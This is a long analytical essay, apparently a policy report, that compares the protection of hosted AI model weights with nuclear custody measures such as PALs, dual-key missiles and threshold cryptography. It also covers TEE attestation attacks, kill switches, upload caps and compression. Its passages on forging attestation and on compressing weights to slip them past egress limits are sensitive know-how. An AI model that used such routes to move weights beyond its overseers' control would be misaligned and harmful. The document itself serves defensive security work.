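| Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces | The host's staff use the model for forbidden purposes | Partly, since they can't remove the safeguards in the approved program | Forbidden requests sent through an ordinary account |
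| Prevent use after seizure by an organised group or foreign power | A government takes the machines | Well for stored files, poorly for a machine that is running | Physical attacks on the machine |

The weak point for the first objective has moved from the air base to headquarters. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover. Requiring two people to approve any change to the key server's rules would help, as two-person control does for nuclear weapons.

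The customer's privacy makes the third objective harder for the supplier to meet. In NVIDIA's design, the supplier never sees the model's inputs or outputs, which is much of the appeal for banks and governments. The supplier therefore can't tell if a host's intelligence service is using the model to plan cyberattacks. Automatic filters inside the approved program would still work, but nobody at the supplier could review what they missed.

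The lock's protection after a seizure depends on whether the machines are on. If someone cuts the power first, the decrypted weights soon disappear from memory, and restarting the machines requires the key. A host planning a seizure would presumably keep the machines running.

### An idle weapon and a running model

Encryption protects stored weights much as a PAL protects a bomb in a vault. But hosted weights are useful only when they run, and they must be decrypted to run because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the computation needs direct access to every weight. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it is not yet practical for large models.

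Once the key server has released the key, only the TEE's isolation protects the weights. PALs have a similar limit, since they no longer secure a bomb once headquarters has sent out the code. That would happen only in a war, whereas a hosted model is unlocked every day.

An attacker can also probe a running model far more often than a PAL, which stops accepting codes after a few wrong ones. A popular model answers requests from strangers all day. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the security researcher Sella Nevo contrasts this with ordinary cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a key can sign or decrypt 100 million times without anyone being able to extract it. Nobody has comparable evidence for a model connected to the internet, and researchers have already recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

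Attackers can also practise on the processors used in a confidential data center, because these are commercial products. A foreign laboratory can buy the same processors and spend years looking for a way in before it attacks the supplier's machines. By contrast, the government kept the design of PALs secret, and nobody outside it could buy a B61 bomb to take apart.

Some researchers are trying to make decrypted weights harder to use if copied. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that the security of weights in GPU memory has received little attention compared with the security of users' data. Its method splits up the weights and shuffles them in memory, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This resembles the disguised switches in PALs. *CloakLM* presents the method as an addition to confidential computing, which is sensible because disguise alone would only delay an attacker.

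### What physical attacks have done to the lock

In 2025 researchers broke several TEEs by attaching devices to the machine's memory. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. The third, *TEE.fail*, worked on the current type and could therefore break the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. The equipment cost less than $1,000. All three attacks require opening the machine, so a remote hacker could not carry them out, but the host's own technicians could.

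Besides reading data out of memory, the researchers extracted the secret keys that a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the main processor's TEE as the anchor for their own protection.

This is worse for a supplier than a leak from one server. The supplier's key server would receive a report that looked correct, send the key, and record nothing unusual, while the weights went to a machine whose operator could read them. The nuclear equivalent would be a caller who sounded exactly like a base commander and persuaded headquarters to read out the code.

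The chip makers did not promise a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations, because its technology was not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) confirmed that the attack also affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and repeated its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing or power use.

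The chip makers' decision to exclude physical attacks by the host is reasonable, given who buys their products. An ordinary cloud customer worries about hackers, other customers on the same machine, and prying administrators. A cloud company that took its servers apart to steal from its customers would soon lose them. The reasoning fails when the host is a government, or answers to one, because a state that wants a frontier model may care very little about losing cloud customers. The excluded attack is the fourth on Wiesner's list.

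Suppliers can still address this by checking which machine an attestation report comes from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes recent work that ties the report to evidence that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data center. A key server could then refuse a valid report from an unknown machine. However, the data center still needs guards. Staff in a locked cage can stop a technician from attaching a device to the memory, while encryption stops administrators and network intruders whom the staff can't see. Nuclear bombs in Europe have both guards and locks for a similar reason. If a host government expels the supplier's staff, only encryption is left to protect the weights, and it is weakest against a host government.

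### Enclosures that destroy their own secrets

Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger lock, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller processor that controlled everything going in or out. If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, the device would erase every secret inside, including the key the chip uses to sign its reports. The owner could also choose to have the device respond by blowing many microscopic fuses, which would ruin the chip.

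This enclosure is very similar to the protective skin of a modern nuclear weapon. In principle, it would also counter the attacks of 2025, because a thief would have to break into it before he could reach the memory. In one way the result would be better than with a bomb, since even a disabled bomb leaves its captor with nuclear material. If the enclosure worked, a captor who triggered the erasure would have only a broken computer and a file he couldn't read.

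American troops can deliberately disable a bomb, but the design by Petrie and colleagues has no equivalent. It would keep the tamper response separate from the rest of the device so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The supplier or a regulator could control the chip only through its software. For example, the device might block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months. A host would find that easier to accept than a chip Washington could destroy remotely, but if the supplier cut the host off, the host could keep using the chip for up to three months.

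Building the enclosure would be harder for a data center than for a weapon. A stored bomb does nothing for years, while an AI chip gives off a lot of heat and constantly exchanges data with other chips, so its enclosure needs openings for cooling and cables. A data center would also need far more enclosures than a weapons storage site. If false alarms ruined one chip in a thousand each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about two a week. Designers would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which would make theft easier.

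The enclosures are still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also want the whole design to be open to inspection so that rival states could trust it, whereas PAL designers relied partly on secrecy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes that AI chips lock themselves when someone tampers with them, but says the firmware changes it recommends would not give perfect security.

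Security specialists seem to think that hardware for protecting weights is worth the effort. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Wider use of confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. In July 2026, both were still listed as work to be done.

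### What the lock costs

Running a model in a TEE seems to slow it less than people once expected. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, compared the same server with and without the protection. A well-configured system lost only 1 to 3 per cent of its speed when answering requests. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, mostly because the GPUs have to encrypt so much traffic between them.

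A badly configured system lost 30 to 40 per cent of its performance. Encrypting the channel between the main processor and the GPU adds about 12 microseconds to each task sent, and a model may need nearly 200 such tasks to produce each piece of an answer. In an artificial test, the protected system took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one when tasks were sent one by one. Bundling them into a single task cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. These figures are for a single server and exclude attestation time, so a model spread over many servers may well slow down more.

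Outages are probably a bigger worry than speed. According to NVIDIA's appendix, a protected model should "fail closed", meaning it refuses to run if the key server is unavailable. It also refuses if a certificate has expired, or if someone has updated the firmware without adding the new version to the approved list. A mistake by either side can therefore stop the service as effectively as deliberately withdrawing the key.

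This is the always/never problem again. Wiesner's answer was to send the code along with the order to fire, but that works less well here because a hosted model has no such order. Machines restart at all hours after updates, faults and power cuts, and they need the key server each time. An hour-long outage of the key server may go unnoticed if nothing restarts, but if the data center loses power during that hour, the whole service stays down until the key server is back.

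A supplier can run several key servers in different places, but each extra server could leak the key, so the supplier would face the choice that Cotter described for PAL codes. Keeping the key server offline, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for risky models, goes further towards "never", because a failed machine cannot return to service until somebody connects the server.

### The kill-switch objection

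To a host, the supplier's key server looks like a kill switch that lets foreigners turn off a model its hospitals and ministries rely on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute governance, who observes that even among allied countries, a remote off-switch in chips could deter many buyers.

Events in 2026 made the fear more concrete. Three weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the United States had shown it could wield an AI "kill switch", and described new European measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* that a national AI programme should be judged by what still runs when a foreign supplier says no. A locked model fails that test because it is designed to run only with the supplier's consent.

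A government that dislikes the lock can choose an open-weight model, which has no lock. The American supplier would then lose the customer and any say in how that country uses AI, so suppliers can't dismiss the objection as national pride.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* responds by proposing limits on the use of such a switch. Several governments would have to authorise a cut-off. A tamper-evident log, open to independent audit, would record every action. The rules would also lapse after a set time unless the parties renewed them. A supplier would give up little by accepting the log and the expiry date, but shared authorisation is much harder to accept. A supplier most needs the switch when a host is misbehaving, and the host might have taken what it wanted by the time several governments had agreed.

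An API leaves the host just as dependent as the lock does, since the supplier can end that service at any time, but this defense of the lock won't satisfy a government that paid for a data center to become less dependent. The host can also stop the service, because, as NVIDIA notes, the operator of the machines can always turn them off or block the network, but only the supplier can start it again.

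NATO's allies accepted PALs, but they had less to lose because a missing code would have mattered only in a war. A country that runs its tax office on a hosted model would notice a missing key within a day. Kennedy's decision to lock American forces' weapons as well as the allies' is a more useful precedent than the allies' acceptance, because a supplier that used the same lock in Virginia as in Abu Dhabi could fairly say that it was not singling anyone out.

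Petrie and colleagues suggest that the same enclosures could instead give another state permanent, private use of a model that it could neither copy nor alter. The supplier would still be protected against theft but could no longer cut the host off. That would make little sense for a supplier's newest model but might be acceptable for an older one, where the supplier has less to fear from misuse and the host mainly wants to know that the service will continue.

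## Dual-key arrangements and shared authority over use

A supplier that holds the only key to a hosted model can shut out its host at any time. Adding a second key is one way to share that power. In a dual-key arrangement for nuclear weapons, the supplier and the host country must both act before a weapon can be used, so either can prevent its use.

The United States and Britain used physical keys to share control over the use of Thor missiles, which were in service from 1959 to 1963. Cryptographers can now do much the same by splitting a secret among several holders, and some writers want governments to share control of AI chips or model weights in this way. A second key could control the rare decisions to start, change or move a hosted model, but not what people ask it every day.

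### The Thor missiles in Britain

Thor was an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. The United States stationed 60 of them in England, where Royal Air Force crews operated them. The warheads stayed under American control because of the McMahon Act (the Atomic Energy Act of 1946), according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the political pressure behind the second key. The Labour opposition was attacking the government over how little it knew about or controlled American nuclear operations in Britain. The government asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. The agreement of February 1958 made any launch a joint decision by the British and American governments.

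The US Strategic Air Command and the Air Ministry in London sent launch orders through separate channels. At the site, an RAF officer's key began the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. A nuclear strike required both keys, because the RAF alone could at most have launched a missile with an unarmed warhead, and the American officer alone could have armed the warhead but not launched it.

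The American veto was weaker than the British one. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, and the missiles never had permissive action links (PALs). Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, but perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed a missile in a crisis. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then began fixing the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses rather than to use them.

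American custody came to depend on the key more than planners had intended. They first meant to store the warheads separately and fit them in a crisis, which would have taken 57 hours from a central store at Lakenheath or 24 hours from the main bases. A missile with its warhead already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 speed took priority over separate storage. Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, heard the objection that if holding one of the firing keys amounted to American custody, the British could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds because they held the other.

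The keys also controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, the head of RAF Bomber Command, put 59 of the 60 missiles at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The American headquarters in Britain would have noticed, but there is no record that senior officials in Washington knew.

### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

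The 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey also had a dual-key system, and Americans controlled the key that enabled the warhead. The Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander, while the Thors came under an agreement between two governments. British officials knew little about the missiles in Turkey. On 28 October 1962, the prime minister's private secretary had to ask the White House whether Turks or Americans manned them.

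Kennedy and his advisers worried enough about unauthorised use of the Jupiters in Turkey to order them destroyed if necessary. Twigge and Scott report no similar alarm about the British crews. The security of the American key depended on the officer holding it, and he was surrounded by the host's forces. Washington's confidence in the arrangement therefore seems to have depended heavily on how much it trusted the ally.

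Two keys also make it easier for a launch to fail. If either side loses its key or misses a message, that can block a launch that both governments want.

### From keys to codes

*Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer 1962), sent to the White House in September 1962, contains the scripts of a briefing by Lemnitzer's staff. The staff had assured the White House that administrative and physical safeguards prevented anyone from using an American nuclear weapon in Europe until the president authorised it. Given what congressmen had seen two years earlier, this overstated the safeguards. The staff also reported progress on the locks Kennedy had ordered that June. Two technicians from Sandia had joined a survey of NATO's weapons, and a new device had followed within six weeks.

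The defense secretary had meanwhile ordered a study of communications with every nuclear site. The American command in Europe was to send unannounced practice release messages down the normal chain to see whether they arrived. An officer at the missile can turn a key immediately, though someone could also take it by force. A code kept elsewhere must reach the site before the weapon can be used, so such tests matter more once codes replace keys.

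Codes also made the arrangement less equal. A Thor missile had a British key and an American key, but only the Americans have the code to a permissive action link (PAL). Chatham House, a research institute in London, still calls the current system dual key because both the United States and the host country must authorise use.

The host's "key" today is its control of the pilots, the aircraft and the base. Chatham House thinks a determined host could in practice prevent use, even though NATO promises consultation only when time and circumstances permit. Chatham House is more worried about a host using the weapons without American consent.

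"Dual key" is a loose description, because use needs two consents but the lock in the weapon enforces only the American one. The term fits Kleine Brogel, where Belgian crews would fly, better than Aviano, where the crews are American and Italy could only try to close the base. A host that refuses also grounds only its own aircraft, and the United States could use other weapons against the same target.

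Hosting weights abroad already works much like a dual-key arrangement, since the host can always switch the machines off. The host doesn't need cryptography for that veto, but it might need cryptography to get a say in how the supplier changes the model.

### Splitting a secret

Threshold cryptography splits a secret among several holders so that a set number of them must combine their shares to use it. A two-of-two scheme requires both holders, while a two-of-three scheme requires any two of the three.

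A two-of-two scheme needs only addition. Suppose the key to a model is 2041. The supplier picks a random number, 6518, as its own share and gives the host 5523. The two shares add up to 12,041, and dropping the leading 1 gives the key. To anyone with only one share, all 10,000 possible keys remain equally likely. Real keys are much longer but can be split the same way. *SecureRouter* (2026), which describes a way to run AI models on private data, uses this kind of split between a user and the company that provides the model.

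The usual method for a two-of-three scheme was published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979. It makes the secret the height of a line at *x* = 0. If the secret is 7, the person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The three holders receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third holders can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so its slope is 4, and subtract 4 from 11 to get 7. One holder alone can't determine the secret, because a line through a single point could have any height at *x* = 0.

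A scheme that needs three shares uses a curve instead of a line, and the method extends to any number of shares. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) applies the method to groups of industrial plants and sets the number of shares required so that every plant must take part. Practical versions also do the arithmetic with remainders, so the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

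In both examples, whoever combines the shares ends up with the whole key. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder do part of the decryption with its own share and pass on only the result. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports a working version in which three sites all had to take part. Its answers matched those from unencrypted data to within two trillionths. The statistical model was small, but an AI model's size should not be much of an obstacle, because the holders would need to decrypt only the short key to the weights. The trusted execution environment that received the key would still have the decrypted weights.

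The choice of threshold is another form of the always/never problem. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance of being unreachable when needed, and a 1 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief:

| Rule | Chance that the holders cannot act | Chance that a thief can act |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| Two-of-two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three-of-three | 3% | 0.0001% |

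Splitting a key between two holders and requiring both shares protects much better against theft than a single holder does, but it doubles the chance of losing access to the key. Requiring any two of three shares is better than a single holder on both counts. These comparisons assume that the holders fail independently, which is optimistic. If all three run the same software, one flaw could expose every share.

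### Chips that need several signatures

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that AI chips could enforce a related arrangement by running certain workloads only when all the parties to an agreement had signed them. Each party would have a private signing key, and the chip would hold the public keys that verify the signatures. The parties would inspect a program and sign its digital fingerprint, and the chip would not run any program with a missing or invalid signature.

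*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this to distributing a veto and adds that it would discourage smuggling, since a diverted chip would be of little use without the signatures. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) mentions a looser version that would require signed messages from a set number of "governors" rather than all of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found no prototype of a chip that requires signatures from more than one party. The open questions include how to manage the keys, how much delay the signatures would add, and what happens when a signatory does not respond. For on-chip controls more generally, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them.

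Two-party approval has worked on a small scale in software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, which develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute. The institute wanted to test an Anthropic model on a confidential set of biology questions. OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, where neither side could read the other's material and each could approve or deny every computation. Once everything was loaded, the test took less than two hours. A dispute between a supplier and a host would strain the method far more, since both parties in the trial wanted it to succeed and had few computations to approve.

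### Joint custody of a model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most explicit plan for sharing custody of weights. Under the plan, a group of democracies would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centers.

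Both measures are meant to protect the other members from the United States, the strongest member, which might otherwise take over the data centers once the project had succeeded. NATO's locks, by contrast, protect American weapons from the countries that host them.

Forethought presents the details as work in progress, and the cryptography would allow a decryption that the voting rules would forbid. The draft treaty names nine founding members, so any six could decrypt the weights, even without the United States. But major decisions such as deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52 per cent, which gives it a veto. The project could fix this conflict by splitting the key in two, giving one half to the United States, and dividing the other half so that any five of the remaining eight members could rebuild it.

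Other plans for joint projects share less authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects the United States to make the main decisions and consult its partners, who could object or leave, because voting or consensus could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of middle-sized AI powers. They also want to avoid slow consensus, and they let the members decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or publish them. Joint custody is probably most realistic among partners of similar strength, because a country that expects to lead a project has little reason to accept an arrangement that prevents it from using the models without its partners' consent.

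Another option is to divide the model instead of its key. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a scheme in which each participant holds a block of the model's layers. Each participant's machine runs its block and passes the result to the next, so nobody needs the full weights. A thief might still collect the blocks one at a time by joining repeatedly under different names. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly apply a random transformation to one block and its inverse to the next. The changes cancel out when the model runs, but blocks taken at different times no longer fit together.

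The method worked on models of about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ten thousand transformations left their performance essentially unchanged, and applying one every 30 seconds made answers take 3 per cent longer. Repairing a mismatched set of blocks took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train the model from scratch.

If each block belonged to a different country and had no spare copy, any one country could stop the model by withdrawing its block. But Long and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only a small share of the machines, and a host with all the blocks on its territory could take them all at once. Spreading the blocks across continents would make the model slow to use. A signal takes roughly 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, and the model would normally need one such round trip for each piece of a word it produces, so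 a user would get at most about 14 pieces a second.

### What a second key could govern

A second key suits decisions that are rare, important and slow enough for people to consider. With hosted weights, there are three obvious candidates:

- **Starting a model.** The trusted execution environment would need a share of the key from each holder before it could decrypt the weights.
- **Changing a model.** The loader would accept new weights or safety filters only with both signatures, so the supplier could not quietly replace the model with a worse one.
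- **Moving a model.** Both holders would have to approve any new machine or site before it could receive the key.

Who should hold the second key depends on the danger. A separate team in the same company would be enough to guard against a rogue administrator at the supplier. To guard against a company taking too much risk abroad, the US government could hold the second key, and the company could not unlock its model at a new foreign site without the government's key. This would enforce the requirements of an export licence cryptographically. Giving the host a key makes sense mainly for approving changes, since the host can already stop the model.

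A second key would not help a host that fears being cut off, because the key lets the host block an action, and a supplier ends the service by refusing to act. Britain wanted its key because it might otherwise have had no say in a launch from its own soil, and a veto addressed that concern. A host that wants continued service would need something like a two-of-three scheme, in which a neutral third party could side with the host to keep the model running, but the supplier would then lose its own veto.

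Key holders also cannot approve each use of a model. If it answered a million questions a day and each answer took ten seconds to check, the work would require about 350 people on eight-hour shifts. The holders could have software sign on their behalf, but that software would be another filter. It would be simpler for them to approve the filter once and require both signatures to change it.

A second key cannot stop someone who already has a decrypted copy of the weights. A Belgian pilot with an unlocked bomb would also be free of the American lock, but he could use the bomb only once, while a person with decrypted weights can run them for years on ordinary chips. Chips that require signatures would stop that person only if they could not get enough chips without that feature.

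### Deadlock and lost shares

In a two-of-two scheme, either government can stop the model by withholding its signature. The system can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a network failure or a cut cable, so the parties have to decide in advance what happens when a signature is missing. If the model keeps running, an attacker can bypass one government's veto by blocking its communications. If the model stops, either government can shut down the service without acknowledging that it meant to.

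Delay is worst when the supplier finds a security flaw. It may need to replace the loader within hours, while the host's officials want weeks to inspect the new version. A sensible compromise is to let either party stop the model alone but require both to restart it or loosen its safeguards. Forethought's plan has a similar imbalance, since it requires two-thirds agreement to decrypt the weights but gives every founder a kill switch. The drawback is that one angry government could interrupt a service that all the others depend on.

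Losing a key share can do more lasting damage than a dispute. If one holder in a two-of-two scheme loses its share and has no backup, nobody can decrypt that copy of the weights again. A supplier with another copy at home can encrypt that one and send it out, so it suffers only a delay. A joint project that deliberately kept no other copy would lose the model and everything it spent on training.

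Backup copies of key shares reduce the risk of being locked out of the weights, but each copy could be stolen. In a two-of-three scheme, any two shares can recover the key, so the weights remain accessible if one share is lost. The remaining two holders should then promptly encrypt the weights under a new key and issue three new shares, because losing a second share before then would lock everyone out. They also have to destroy every copy of the weights encrypted under the old key, or a thief who found the missing share would need only one more old share to decrypt them.

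## Copying, and why counting objects does not protect software

Besides relying on guards and code locks, NATO's custodial units have always been able to detect the theft of a nuclear bomb by counting the bombs in the vault. A count would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. The supplier may never find out that a second copy exists.

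A supplier can instead limit and inspect the data that leaves the machines holding the weights. The files are so large that a strict limit could lengthen a theft from a few hours to several months. Research since late 2025 suggests ways thieves could shorten that time and ways suppliers could catch them. But neither limits nor inspection would stop someone from walking out with a copy on a storage device.

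### What a count can establish

Each bomb has a serial number, and the squadron on each base accounts for the bombs it holds. If the list has twelve numbers and the vaults contain eleven bombs, the squadron knows something has gone wrong before anyone has worked out how. People still have to do the counting. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Nobody noticed for about a day and a half, though a proper count at any time would have exposed the error.

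A supplier can also keep an inventory of weights by listing every machine that holds a copy and computing a digital fingerprint of each file, which shows whether anyone has altered it. Neither the list nor the fingerprints would change if someone stole a copy. The number of legitimate copies also changes throughout the day as machines start, fail and restart, so there is no fixed total to check against.

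Inspecting a data center has the same weakness as counting objects. An inspector at Kleine Brogel can open a vault and see whether the bombs are there, but an inspector at a data center can't establish that no one has copied the weights. The data center inspector can examine seals, settings and logs to judge how hard a theft would have been.

Recovering a stolen copy of model weights achieves much less than recovering a lost bomb. After an American bomber broke up over Spain in 1966, the United States searched for about 80 days for a hydrogen bomb on the sea floor. The search made sense because once the Navy had the bomb, nobody else could get it. If police seized a thief's drive, the supplier would only get back weights it still had, and the thief might have ten more copies. A government that agreed to delete stolen weights could not prove that it had kept no copies.

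This makes theft harder to deter. A state that stole an American bomb would expect the United States to notice quickly and respond, but one that copies weights can reasonably hope to go unnoticed. The guards' incentives also change, because a squadron could not hide a missing bomb for long, but a company that suspects a leak can decide the evidence is too thin to report.

Losing a model to theft is also worse than losing a bomb in one respect, because the thief can copy the model, run it on thousands of machines, or give it away and still have it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which discusses models that anyone may download, argues that no country acting alone is likely to contain something so easy to copy. The same would apply to a stolen model once the thief had published it.

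A host that signs an agreement with a lasting duty of secrecy, like the 1961 agreement with France, is bound by that duty, but someone who steals the weights is not.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) starts from the fact that weights can leave a data center only if someone carries them out, for example on a hard drive, or sends them through the internet connection. An egress limit restricts the second route by capping how much data may leave in a given time.

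Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, so the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in 16,000 seconds. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day makes the same theft far slower:

| Situation | Data to send | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, no cap | 2 terabytes | About 4.4 hours |
| Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
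| Same cap, weights compressed sixteenfold | 125 gigabytes | 12.5 days |

The cap works no matter how the intruder got in, because it depends only on the size of the file. But it has to cover the whole site. If each of 1,000 servers could send out 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controlled them all could take a different piece from each and have the full 2 terabytes in about five hours.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave its systems. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. The company expects eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for an intruder who had largely taken over its systems to get the weights out before being caught. But its security policy at the time, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, did not aim to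 stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Such insiders are among the people a supplier should worry about most when its weights are hosted abroad.

A low cap limits how many customers can be served, because their answers have to leave through the same connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A 10-gigabyte cap would then leave room for roughly 330,000 users. If each of them also asked for one picture a day, the cap would cover only about 6,500 users.

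### Making room for honest traffic

A supplier can serve more people under the same upload cap by compressing the answers. Ryan Greenblatt described one method in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). The data center has an inner zone, which holds the valuable model, and an outer zone, which serves customers. Both zones also have a weaker model whose loss the supplier could accept. The weaker model predicts what the strong one will write, so the inner zone sends only corrections to the prediction, and predictable words take almost no data to send.

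Greenblatt hoped that each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, might need only 0.1 bits. Suppose the model with a trillion weights writes 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime, about as many as a developer might use to train it. At 0.1 bits each, all its answers would total 250 gigabytes. Even an intruder who controlled every outgoing bit could not get 2 terabytes of weights out before the supplier retired the model.

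Measured results fall short of that. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed real chatbot conversations using a small open model with add-ons for different subjects. They reduced the text, without losing a word, to about a tenth of its size by their measure, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, the 20 trillion tokens would need 3.75 terabytes, nearly twice the size of the weights. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible cut this to roughly half a bit per original token, but the customer then gets a shorter text.

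Even so, lossless compression to 1.5 bits per token would let a supplier serve about 8 million of those text-only users under the 10-gigabyte cap, instead of 330,000.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model answers a question, puts ten yes-or-no questions about its own work to a stronger model, and then revises its answer. Only the ten one-bit replies have to leave the protected zone. On easier tests, the small model went on to solve 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that only the stronger model had previously got right. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 per cent.

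Those figures overstate the method's benefit, because the stronger model could see the correct answers while it replied. When the small model answered its own questions, it often did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems it recovered 19 per cent by itself and 23 per cent with help, and on a set of competition problems it did better alone. The tests also covered only subjects whose answers can be marked right or wrong. A supplier could perhaps use ten-bit answers for a model too dangerous to expose in any other way, but few customers would accept them from an ordinary service.

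### How far a thief can compress the weights

Thieves can use compression too. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, often to half or a quarter of their original size, but the compressed model has to work immediately and run fast. Brown and colleagues noticed that a thief, who needs neither, can compress the weights until the model barely works, get them out, and then repair the damage with a little more training on his own machines.

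One test compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, by cutting each weight from 16 bits to 1.15. The model was then retrained on a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in its original training. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The compression was reported as sixteenfold, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to fourteen.

The method worked less well on a model with 7 billion weights. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on a test where guessing gives about 25. At 3 bits, which is only a fivefold reduction in size, it scored 65.5 per cent. The model was retrained on just 50 million tokens, so a thief who retrained it for longer might recover more of the lost score.

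The paper's most alarming figure is a 160-fold reduction for a model with 70 billion weights. For that result, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the model could still answer questions, so it is a reason for more research rather than an estimate of the danger. The sixteenfold reduction is also uncertain for a frontier model, which is far larger than any model tested. If a company already runs its model at 8 or 4 bits per weight, the 2-terabyte figure already includes some of the saving.

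To see what compression does to the risk, Brown and colleagues modelled a theft of 1.8 trillion weights through ordinary answers. The time needed is the size of the compressed file divided by the data the thief can hide each day. They assumed that he controls up to 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, and can use at most a tenth of the data those users receive. Putting their upper figures into the formula gives these times:

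| What users receive | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 to 5 hours |

The kind of output a model produces affects the speed of theft at least as much as compression does. A supplier would make theft much slower, without changing the weights, by hosting only a text service abroad and generating pictures and speech elsewhere.

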